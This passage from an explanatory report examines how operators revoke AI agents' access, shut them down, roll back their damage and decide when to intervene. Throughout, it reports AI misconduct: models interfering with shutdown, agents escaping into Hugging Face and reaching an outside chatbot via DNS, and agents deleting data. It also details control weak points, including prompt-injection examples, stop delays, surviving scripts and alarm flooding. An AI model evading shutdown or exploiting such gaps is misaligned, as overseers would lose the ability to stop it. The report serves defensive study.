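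*Identity Management for Agentic AI* also proposes limiting the number of operations a credential allows, since an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. With a limit of 50, an agent deleting about 466 files a second, the rate alleged in the Claude Code case, would have to stop after roughly a tenth of a second. The limit would not have saved PocketOS's database, which took one operation to delete.

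### Sub-agents and work already handed over

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents. In some designs, an agent can make a weaker version of its own token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no record of which agents to notify when it revokes the original. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* called revocation along such a chain of agents "largely unsolved" in 2025. The system that receives a token can check every link in the chain each time the token is used, but longer chains take longer to check. If each check took 20 milliseconds, a chain of five links would add a tenth of a second to every call.

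A system that checks the links still needs a rule for which agents should lose access. *VERA* (2026) defines exactly what authority an agent loses when someone withdraws one link. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent path to it is still valid. If the sales and legal departments both use the same translation agent and the company revokes the sales department's authority, the agent could keep working for the legal department. An agent that needs permission from both departments would require a different rule, as *VERA* acknowledges.

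Even after every token is revoked, work that no longer needs one can continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a worker agent that serves two clients, A and B. A task for A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the process exit, but the worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Cutting off the worker would also stop its valid work for B, while leaving it running might let A's leftover work go through under B's authority.

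Zhu and Wang's protocol first gives A's authority a new version number, so nobody can obtain further permissions under the old one. Each provider then sets up a fence, a check that rejects work relying on the old version at the point where an action would become final. The protocol also accounts for every message in transit between providers, because two providers can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. Work that B's authority alone covers can continue after it is explicitly switched to that authority.

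The protocol reports that A's authority can no longer cause an effect, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a timeout as success. In the tests, the late action went through in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task and in one where the protocol retired the old version without fences. The late action failed in all four runs with fences, including one after a restart. No real cloud provider took part, so the tests check the protocol's logic but not whether providers would cooperate. Zhu and Wang concede that a provider can't contribute to a positive result if it offers no way to query or block its pending work.

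### Giving the agent less to revoke

An agent that starts with fewer permissions has fewer to revoke. Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions on 19 October 2026 with this aim. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), an agent gets only the permissions an approved task needs, and never more than its user has. These permissions shrink or expire as the task changes or ends, while the user keeps theirs. For instance, an agent that checks expense claims might be able to read a claim but not approve the payment.

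A related feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, reacts to signs of risk. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), it can let an agent read data but not write it, narrow the range of resources or require a person's approval. Microsoft envisages isolating or stopping the agent when the risk is higher. Blocking only writes is attractive when the evidence is weak, because a false alarm disrupts less work than if the agent lost all its access.

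So far there is little independent evidence that this works. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, examined the preview on 17 November. He found a portal that checks for excessive permissions and has a setting to fix them, and rules that stop one agent from holding two incompatible roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. But many types of resource were unsupported, and some applications showed "Unable to check". He notes that the new page alone doesn't demonstrate the whole process Microsoft announced, and he doesn't expect anyone to adopt the feature in its current state.

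JetStream's product can isolate one agent while the others keep running. To do this, it uses a map of each identity's entitlements (the access it has). Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports that the company records this map in what it calls AI Blueprints. For each action, the product considers who requested it, which agent carried it out, what the system was apparently meant to do and which employee is responsible for the agent. JetStream claims that this lets the kill switch "revoke exactly the right access" in one reversible action, but offers no test results.

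The claim depends on each agent having its own entitlements. If an agent shares a service account with twelve other programs, an accurate map can show the administrator which programs will stop when the account is revoked, but the administrator can't revoke it for the agent alone. The map would also omit a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

### Narrowing the agent's tools step by step

A platform can also withdraw permissions one tool at a time without changing the agent's tokens. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call the list doesn't allow. The rules cover the arguments as well as the tool, so they can allow an agent to send Slack messages to only one person.

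A language model writes the first list of tools the agent may use, based on the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the instruction fools the model, it may propose adding a tool for sending email.

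Progent doesn't rely on the model to notice the attack. Let P be the set of calls the current rules allow and P′ the set that the proposed rules would allow. A change takes effect automatically only if

P′ ⊆ P

meaning that every call allowed afterwards was already allowed before. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the check. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one has to count as an expansion too, or an attacker could hide a new permission among the removals.

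Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rules.

| Test and agent model | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
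| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Based on the lower rows, Progent still seems to help models that already resist such attacks fairly well, though there are fewer successful attacks left to prevent.

Shi and colleagues got these results by approving every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval rule, the part of the design with a formal guarantee, therefore stopped none of the attacks. The low rates show that the model rarely wrote rules an attacker could use. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Ordinary users probably wouldn't do as well, since Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. Progent would at least prompt them less often, because only 6% of updates in AgentDojo needed approval.

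*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten rules are prone to error, and that an update after a malicious tool result may loosen the limits. The approval rule answers the second objection if people read what they approve. When a company installs Progent as a proxy between the agent and outside tools, Progent doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools, so the company would still have to revoke any stored keys the agent can reach.

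### Withdrawing a tool when the agent reads untrusted text

The attack on the inbox needed text from a stranger and a tool that could send data out. A monitor can take away the tool when the text arrives, without judging whether the text is malicious. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves when this is enough. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and summarises it for her. The email tells the agent to fetch a web address containing the account number. If the monitor revokes the web tool when the agent reads the email, the agent can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it.

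The monitor has to revoke an agent's tool for sending messages no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content, such as an outside email, and must not give the tool back during that run. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, it could send the secret before the revocation. Revoking the tool between the two reads doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may already have other private data in memory.

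Dongol's standard compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals to an attacker only what the reference agent would also reveal. An assistant whose job is to send Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass, but it fails if an email makes it send her password reset code too. A computer-checked proof shows that early revocation meets this standard, provided that each hidden instruction causes only one call and that the model obeys such instructions on a schedule fixed in advance.

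Revoking permissions early can prevent an agent from finishing its task. For example, an agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't do so without the tool for sending. The security standard doesn't measure this problem, because the reference agent loses the tool as well. Even a monitor that refused every call would meet the standard, so a company has to measure completed tasks separately.

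Approval can give the tool back for one message. But if Alice approves "send" in general, a hidden instruction can use her approval to send private data before her own reply goes out. Approving the exact text prevents this, because the monitor then blocks any other message. Even then, an attacker who can time the agent's messages may learn whether the private data matches the reply.

The proof applies only to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. It doesn't cover Codex and Claude Code, which choose each tool call as they go. A company could still revoke a coding agent's web access whenever the agent opens a file from an outside source, which would close one obvious way for stolen data to leave. But the company would have no proof that there were no other ways, and many coding tasks need web access after the agent has opened its first outside file.

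## How is a running agent shut down, and what does shutdown leave undone?

An agent that has lost an access token or a tool keeps running and may find another way to do what the operator was trying to prevent, so the operator may want to stop it altogether. Vendors and laboratories use "shutdown" and "kill switch" for at least four different operations, each of which leaves something undone.

### Four operations called shutdown

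Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. Its harness runs on the company's server and calls a model that an AI developer hosts. The agent has started a copying script that will take an hour. Twenty minutes in, someone notices that the records are going to the wrong database.

| Operation | What stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The harness, so the agent makes no more tool calls | The copying script; any tool that restarts the agent |
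| Refuse it model output | The choice of new actions | The harness and the copying script |
| Cut its network or tool access | Contact with the database and other outside services | Programs and files on the server; the agent too, if its model runs there |
| Disable the whole fleet | Every agent, by one of the methods above | Whatever that method leaves behind, for every agent |

If the operator ends only the harness's process, a script it started may keep running, because operating systems generally let a program continue after the one that started it has ended. Many servers also run a tool that restarts any program that crashes. Unless someone turns that tool off, it may treat the shutdown as a crash and restart the agent within seconds.

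Blocking model output does not stop the harness from running the commands the model requested in its last reply, and there may be several. Cutting the network would interrupt the copying of records, but about a third of them would already be in the wrong place.

Disabling the whole fleet of agents makes sense when nobody knows which one is at fault, or when they all use the same faulty model, but it also interrupts every harmless task.

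### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI's Control Room works by refusing model output. It covers what OpenAI calls "every research inference workload", where inference means running a model to produce output. These workloads include training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (broadly, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead) and returns a job ID.
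2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this ID to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. Before it answers, the engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If the answer is yes, the model generates its response and the engine returns it to the job.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks the ID as stopped.
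6. The next time the engine asks about that ID, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The shutdown does not depend on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports OpenAI's reason for this design, which is that researchers write their own job code and change it often, making it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The inference engines share a small number of uniform code paths. If OpenAI had put the stop in each job's code, one researcher's mistake could have left a job without it. The job ID also works across engines, so one order can stop a job that uses several models, as CIOL explains.

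The design depends on every model running behind an engine that requests permission. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. These checks would not cover models that belong to others, even if they were perfect on OpenAI's own machines. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. Control Room can cut off a job's access to OpenAI's models, but an agent that can reach someone else's chatbot could still get text from it.

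Control Room doesn't cover customers' agents either. Raj reports that OpenAI serves its customers from separate, more centralised infrastructure, which already had ways to take down a model. Taking down a model would presumably affect everyone who uses it, so a company that wants to stop one of its agents needs its own way to shut it down.

### What happens if Control Room fails

Control Room is designed to fail closed. If an error or an attacker takes it offline, the engines deny all inference requests until it is working again, according to The Indian Express. When OpenAI announced the system, this applied only to research on its most advanced ("frontier") models. The Insider reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

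As with a token issuer, a Control Room outage therefore stops harmless work too. Letting agents keep running during an outage would be less safe, because an attacker, or an agent that had broken into the infrastructure, could escape the stop by disabling Control Room. Under the present design, disabling it would cut off the agent's own model output as well.

The same behaviour gives OpenAI a crude way to disable the whole fleet. If staff deliberately took Control Room offline, every research job would lose its model output, and nobody would need to list the jobs first. But staff could not let selected jobs continue.

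### Why it can take 35 seconds

The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions. An engine that is still relying on a stored permission when the stop order arrives can keep serving the job until that permission expires.

OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the maximum delay. If the delay comes entirely from permissions that last 35 seconds, and stop orders arrive at random moments, a single engine would take about half that time to stop on average. A job that uses many engines would usually take closer to the full 35 seconds, because it stops completely only when the last stored permission expires.

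An agent that makes one model call every two seconds could make about 17 more calls in 35 seconds. A job running 1,000 such agents could make about 17,500 more. Each reply can also request several tool calls, so the number of actions could be higher. Seventeen more calls may add little to the damage if an agent is slowly searching a network, but PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay down to zero. It could check every request live, but it would then have to handle the traffic that the cache now avoids. Alternatively, Control Room could send each stop order straight to the engines so that they discard the stored permission. Neither change would shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which is not counted in the 35 seconds.

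The job's code also keeps running after the engine refuses the job. If an agent has written and started a program that tries passwords on another company's server, Control Room's refusal doesn't stop the program, because it no longer needs the model. Someone also has to end that process or cut its connection.

CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The design is sound as described, but OpenAI is the only source for how well it works.

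### CrowdStrike's switch at launch

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors and controls the agents on a company's machines. In its announcement, CrowdStrike says a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", stop it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. An authorised administrator gives the order, and the product records it in an audit trail.

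News reports differ on how much of this customers could use at launch. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* and Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* both describe the switch as available immediately and mention no limit. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* includes the announcement's qualification that the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the laptop or server where the agent runs. A second announcement from CrowdStrike (2026) repeats the qualification in its list of what is available now.

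| Function | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Stop an agent at the AI Gateway | Available |
| Terminate an agent on the endpoint | Planned "soon" |
| Stop an agent from launching again | Listed as available |
| Cut off an agent's access to the company network | Announced as part of the switch, with no separate date |

The AI Gateway is a model gateway, so stopping an agent there is much more like cutting off its model output than ending its process. As with Control Room, a script the agent has already started could keep running.

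CrowdStrike says that products which only watch the network can't stop an agent's action, because the agent acts on the endpoint, and that they "go blind" when an agent uses a model on the same machine. Until termination on the endpoint is available, CrowdStrike's own stop at the gateway has the same weakness. Other parts of Falcon Guardian may help in the meantime. It can block some malicious activity from inside popular agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, though this doesn't end the agent's process, and on Windows it can inspect an endpoint's AI traffic.

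The two announcements also differ on the scope of the block on relaunching. One limits it to the machine or group of machines that the administrator selects, while the other describes it as organisation-wide. An agent that can run on 30 servers can restart on 29 of them if the block covers only one. Neither announcement gives how long the switch takes, so customers can't compare it with Control Room's 35 seconds.

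### How much to stop

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers an Agent Kill Switch with scopes ranging from a single request, where it only blocks an action, to a whole account, where it shuts down the entire fleet of agents. TechRadar reports that a product from the security firm Straiker can similarly suspend one agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline completely.

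A choice of shutdown scopes helps only if the operator can tell which agent is causing the trouble. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". Mitiga competes for the same security budgets, but he has a point. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and finds that one of them is changing prices. If the operator can use the logs to narrow the search to five, they can stop those five and leave 45 running. If all 50 sign in through the same service account, the operator may be unable to narrow the search and has to choose between stopping every agent and letting the changes continue.

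Where the harm is serious, it probably makes sense to stop the whole group first and release agents as staff clear them. Stopping 49 harmless agents for an hour loses a known amount of work, whereas nobody knows what the other agent would do in that hour. The choice is harder if people depend on the agents, for example to answer emergency calls. The company then needs a replacement ready before it can safely shut them down.

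California may eventually require a kill switch for advanced AI systems. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert panel to consider one that could completely halt such a system.

### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

In tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An agent can do this without any wish to survive. If it has been told to finish a task, it can treat a script that is about to end the task as an obstacle. An agent clearing up a slow server might even end the monitoring program by mistake, because it doesn't recognise the name.

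A shutdown script on the agent's own machine is therefore a weak control if the agent can edit files and end processes there. Control Room's check is better placed because the engine, which the job's code doesn't run, refuses the request before the model produces anything. CrowdStrike's sensor runs on the same machine as the agent, so its reliability depends partly on whether the agent has the rights to disable it. A company can reduce that risk by running its agents without administrator rights.

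A stop that applies to one job ID fails if the stopped job can register under a new ID or borrow another job's ID. CrowdStrike's block on relaunching addresses the same problem on a company's own machines. The agent must also have no access to the account that issues or cancels stop orders. That account also needs protection from human attackers, who could use a fleet-wide switch to halt a company's work.

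Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wanted to build a shutdown switch into the chips and clusters that run the models. In a keynote reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* in September 2025, he argued that most safety work happens in software and assumes that the hardware will work as intended, including that someone can always switch it off. A hardware switch would be difficult for an agent to alter through software. However, it could also stop other jobs running on the same chips, and it could not stop a program that the agent had already started on someone else's server.

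### What remains after the agent has stopped

Stopping or quarantining an agent does not undo the actions it has completed. An action interrupted partway can be more confusing, because part of it has already happened.

An agent is paying 400 invoices. For each one, it orders a bank transfer and then marks the invoice as paid. If an operator stops it just after it orders the transfer for invoice 251, the records still show that invoice as unpaid, so the agent may pay the supplier twice when it restarts. Reversing the two steps doesn't help, because an agent stopped between them would have marked the invoice as paid without ordering the transfer, and the supplier would never get the money.

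The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank recognises a repeated order and ignores it. The harness could also finish the current invoice before stopping. Finishing the invoice is sensible if the agent's fault is harmless, but not if the agent may be paying a fraudster.

Some of the agent's work may not have started yet. If it scheduled a task for 2 a.m., the server's scheduler will run the task even if the agent no longer exists. The agent may also have started a sub-agent under another account, or saved a copy of the customer list in a shared folder that the company backs up every night. Each of these needs its own search. The agent's log is a good place to start, but it may not list everything the agent's scripts did.

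Messages to other agents are particularly easy to overlook. Suppose the invoice agent, before it was stopped, misread a letter and told the purchasing agent that a supplier had new bank details. The purchasing agent has done nothing wrong and is still running, so next week it pays the wrong account. Besides stopping any queued work, the operator has to trace what the stopped agent told others and correct it. Zhu and Wang's fences, which reject work under a cancelled authority, wouldn't block the payment, because the purchasing agent makes it under its own valid authority.

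### Saving the state and undoing the damage

The operator should save the state of the agent and of the systems it has changed before anyone starts repairs. A restart can wipe whatever the agent held only in memory, and a rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) can overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. Refusing model output leaves the job's code running, so its memory and files can stay in place for investigators, unless the refusal makes the code crash. Ending the process at once loses some of this evidence, but may be worth it if the process is still doing harm.

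The simplest form of rollback is to restore a snapshot, a full copy from an earlier moment. Suppose a company copies its order database every hour, and an agent corrupts 200 records at 2.40 p.m. Staff stop the agent at 2.50 and restore the copy from 2.00. The 200 records are correct again, but the company has lost the orders everyone else entered in the 50 minutes after that copy was made.

Undoing only the agent's changes avoids most of that loss. This requires a log of the value that each change replaced, and the software has to undo the changes in reverse order. If the agent changed a price from $10 to $12 and then to $1, the software restores $12 and then $10. Undoing the changes in their original order would restore $10 first and leave the price at $12.

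Even a complete log isn't always enough to repair the records. If a customer corrected her address at 2.45 in one of the corrupted records, restoring the old record would erase her correction. Software can detect that someone else has changed the record since the agent did, but a person may have to decide which parts to keep.

Neither method works directly on systems that belong to others. A company can't restore its bank's records to how they were at 2 p.m. It can only take a new action to offset the old one, such as asking for a refund, and the other side may refuse. If an agent has published a customer list, no later action can offset that, since people may already have copied it.

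Undoing an agent's changes after shutdown depends mostly on what was saved beforehand. The harness or a gateway has to save the old values before each change, because the agent might skip this step or record the values wrongly. A company can also require a recent copy before any destructive action, as Ferrando's monitor did when it blocked a repair that lacked a fresh checkpoint.

The rollback should also wait until the leftover work has stopped. If the 2 a.m. task is still scheduled, it can corrupt the restored records again. Giving the repair to the agent that caused the damage would be unwise, since Abdelwahab observed that agents can make things worse while trying to fix a mistake.

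### Starting again

If the harness has saved an agent's trajectory, it can easily restart the agent where it stopped by loading the saved text back into the prompt. But that text may include what caused the problem. If the agent read a web page with a hidden instruction at step 60 and the operator stopped it at step 140, resuming from step 140 gives the model the same instruction again.

The operator would do better to roll the agent's trajectory back to step 59 and keep the agent away from that page. The operator also has to restore the agent's files and databases to their state at step 59. Otherwise the agent may repeat changes it has already made, because its history no longer mentions them. Conversely, if the operator restores the database but leaves the trajectory at step 140, the agent will treat work that the rollback removed as finished.

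Going back to an earlier state doesn't help if the agent went wrong without any outside cause, since it may do the same again. The operator then has to change the model, its instructions or its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access. It used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and gave users more control over the model's work. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

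Restarting a fleet takes longer. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some runs of its frontier models in research clusters, including those that could execute code. It says meeting its new security standards for these environments brought great cost and delays to its research. After a second pause in September, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. As long as the disconnection holds, the models can't get out over the internet, whatever they do. It may not hold, since OpenAI had also meant to isolate the environment from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

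## Should a person or a machine decide to intervene?

People at OpenAI ordered both of those pauses after agents had already escaped. Stopping an agent before it does harm means deciding earlier, on weaker evidence. Control Room accepts a stop order from a person or a monitoring system. Which should give the order depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and how long the decision takes.

### When a stop is worth its cost

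Suppose a monitor flags a run, and the probability that the run is harmful is p. Stopping a harmless run costs the company C in lost work and delay, and letting a harmful run continue costs L. On average, stopping costs (1 − p)C and carrying on costs pL, so stopping is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

If C is $500 and L is $50,000, the threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. The company should stop even a run with a 2% chance of being harmful, because a hundred needless stops cost the same as one harmful run.

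The threshold depends on the agent's job. It rises to 50% if the agent routes emergency calls and a needless stop would also cost $50,000. L includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so at PocketOS L fell sharply once the database was gone.

The company has to estimate p from the share of past alarms with the same score that were real, because a monitor's score of 0.9 doesn't mean that p is 90%. In the earlier example of 10 million trajectories, 0.9% of the first-stage alarms were real, compared with 45% of those that the second stage confirmed. At the costs above, a confirmed alarm easily justifies a stop, but a first-stage alarm falls just short.

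A hold needs much less evidence. Suppose software can freeze the run for ten minutes while someone reviews it, and the delay and the reviewer's time cost $20. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the hold is worth it when p × $50,000 exceeds $20, so p must be above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Reviewers make mistakes, so the real threshold is somewhat higher, but even the first-stage alarm would probably be reliable enough to justify a hold.

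### What it costs to wait for a person

Not every control can freeze a run. If the agent keeps working while a person decides, the harm may keep growing. Let d be the harm that a harmful run does per minute. Waiting costs pd per minute on average, and a needless stop costs (1 − p)C on average, so the two are equal after

t = (1 − p)C / (pd)

If the harm grows by $1,000 a minute and the alarm has a 10% chance of being real, t is 4.5 minutes. If the person takes longer than that, the company would do better to stop the run at once, even if the person always gets the answer right. With a 1% chance, t is almost 50 minutes. So the company can often wait for a person to check a weak alarm, but not a strong one. If all the harm happens in a single step, as at PocketOS, the formula doesn't apply and any wait may be too long.

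Nobody can work out C and L calmly while an agent is misbehaving. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises companies to prepare one decision tree in advance. It should cover what they can isolate "without breaking production" (roughly C) and what they would lose by doing nothing (roughly L).

The formula is least useful when the stakes are highest. If a laboratory put the cost of an escaped model at $5 billion, a $500 stop would be worth it even if the probability of escape, p, were only one in ten million. No monitor can measure p that precisely, and the $5 billion is also a guess. In such cases, a rule listing which events require a stop is easier to follow than a calculation.

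### Three rules in use

OpenAI's August 2026 procedure is a rule of this kind. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule and says the pause must then be immediate.

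The burden of proof is on continuing the run, since a team that still has doubts after half an hour has to pause it. This makes sense when L is much larger than C. But the run continues during that half hour, and at $1,000 a minute it could do $30,000 of damage before the deadline. OpenAI also doesn't mention a timer that would pause the run if nobody answered the page.

Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If so, the team would have had plenty of time, though OpenAI was again judging its own system in hindsight.

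OpenAI wants to go further and develop "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Control Room can already accept commands from a monitoring system, so the main obstacle is probably trusting the monitors rather than building the shutdown mechanism.

MuleSoft has its customers' staff decide whether to intervene. Its product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes two policies that a customer applies to each gateway between its agents and a model. One checks for signs of trouble, such as leaked personal data or an attempt to gain more privileges. The other blocks an agent's access to the model, but only after a reviewer has opened the agent's history, chosen "Quarantine agent" and confirmed the choice. The audit log records who quarantined the agent and when.

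By default, after raising an alert, the product waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent with the same type of problem and the same verdict. Customers can shorten the wait to a minute. If they don't, and the reviewer misses the first alert, the agent could carry on for an hour before the next one arrives.

| Rule | Who decides | What the agent does meanwhile | If nobody responds |
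|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The paged teams | Keeps running | No automatic pause described |
| OpenAI's goal for severe issues | Software | Runs until the stop takes effect | The stop goes ahead |
| MuleSoft | A reviewer at the customer | Keeps running | Keeps running and stays in the review queue |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A second model, for each action it checks | Waits for the verdict | After repeated refusals, the run ends |

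MuleSoft also says that a customer can undo a mistaken quarantine "in seconds". That is a good reason to quarantine first and review afterwards. MuleSoft currently reviews first, which gives up much of the benefit of being able to undo a mistake. Reviewing first makes more sense for an agent whose work breaks when it stops partway, because restoring its access doesn't repair an interrupted job.

### What software does better

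Speed is the obvious reason to automate intervention. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards agency. Some of them warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The number of agents matters too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had raised one alarm, a reviewer spending ten minutes per alarm would have needed about 117 hours. Software can group related alarms so that a person makes one decision instead of 700. But the software has then already made part of the decision, because any agent it leaves out of the group keeps running.

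Human reviewers also get tired and are not always on duty. The approval fatigue that affects permission prompts could affect security alarms too, and an alarm at 3 a.m. may have to wait until someone wakes up. A reviewer who always accepts the monitor's verdict only delays the response. A company can check whether reviewers are doing this by mixing in test alarms whose correct answer it already knows.

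### What people do better

A person may have information that the monitor lacks, for example that the network scan it flagged is a test the head of security ordered that afternoon. Software could check a list of approved tests, but that would help only if someone had added this one.

People can also choose a response that fits the situation, if they have enough information. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that can't see why an AI system acted or how far the damage extends may suspend far more than they need to. An automatic rule can also suspend too much if it stops everything in every uncertain case.

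If a stop halts payroll, somebody has to be accountable for it. When a person triggers the stop, the log can record who pressed the button. When the stop is automatic, responsibility should fall on whoever approved the rule and its threshold, so the company should record that person's name and the version of the rule that fired. Automation moves the human decision to an earlier and usually calmer moment, but the person who sets the rule can't foresee every case.

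Most of these arguments apply to different moments of the same incident. Software is better placed to hold an action in the first seconds, when little is known and a mistake is easy to undo. Deciding whether to release the agent or shut down the other 49 takes context, and a mistake does more harm, so a person is better placed to make that decision. If the person doesn't answer in time, the hold should stay in place unless keeping the agent on hold would be dangerous.

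Organisations need to practise intervening, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. The drill has to test the agents together, because an agent that stops when alone may behave differently in a group. A useful drill would also measure how long staff took to respond to the alert.

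### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Automatic stops give attackers a new way to disrupt a service. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent shuts down whenever its monitor detects hidden instructions in a message. Anyone could then take the agent offline by sending hidden instructions that are easy to detect, without having to fool the agent or break into anything.

Such an attack also undermines the threshold. Suppose the monitor normally raises 20 alarms a month and ten are real, so p is 50%. If an attacker adds 980 false alarms, p drops to 1%, and a previously sensible rule becomes barely worth following. At $500 per needless stop, the added alarms would cost the company $490,000.

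Human review doesn't remove the problem. At ten minutes each, the 980 false alarms would take about 163 hours to review, and the ten real ones could wait a long time. A rule like OpenAI's, under which staff pause whatever they can't clear in 30 minutes, could also lead to many pauses when there are many alarms. Outsiders have few ways to influence a laboratory's research runs, but they can try to influence a customer-service agent through the messages they send it.

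There are several ways to make the attack less worthwhile:

- The response can start small. Software can withhold the suspicious message, or take away the agent's tools for sending data while it handles that message. The attacker then mostly disrupts their own conversation.
- The stop can be narrow. Axios reports that MuleSoft's switch can halt a single session, so the shop's other customers could still get help.
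- The company can make reversal quick. If a false alarm costs $20 instead of $500, the 980 messages cost $19,600. Staff would need a way to release many sessions together, because clicking through them one at a time could take all day.

Responding to what the agent does rather than what it reads also helps. A hidden instruction to send out the customer list is a reason for suspicion, but an attempt to send the list is much better evidence, and an attacker can't cause that attempt without misleading the agent. This works only if the monitor can block the attempt before the list is sent.

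Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and services, according to NIST workshop participants cited in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report calls for more work on containment based on what the agent has permission to use, wherever it is running. A company could let software stop one session based on a message, but require a person's approval or an independent record, such as a network log, before stopping the whole fleet.

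### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which puts the system on the market, must supply it in a form that lets its assigned overseers monitor how it operates, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

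The stop must halt the system "in a safe state". For an agent such as the one paying invoices, that may require more than cutting off its model. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for stopping a system, and it doesn't prevent software from stopping one first, as long as people can also intervene. Besides giving people a way to stop the system, the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

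These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
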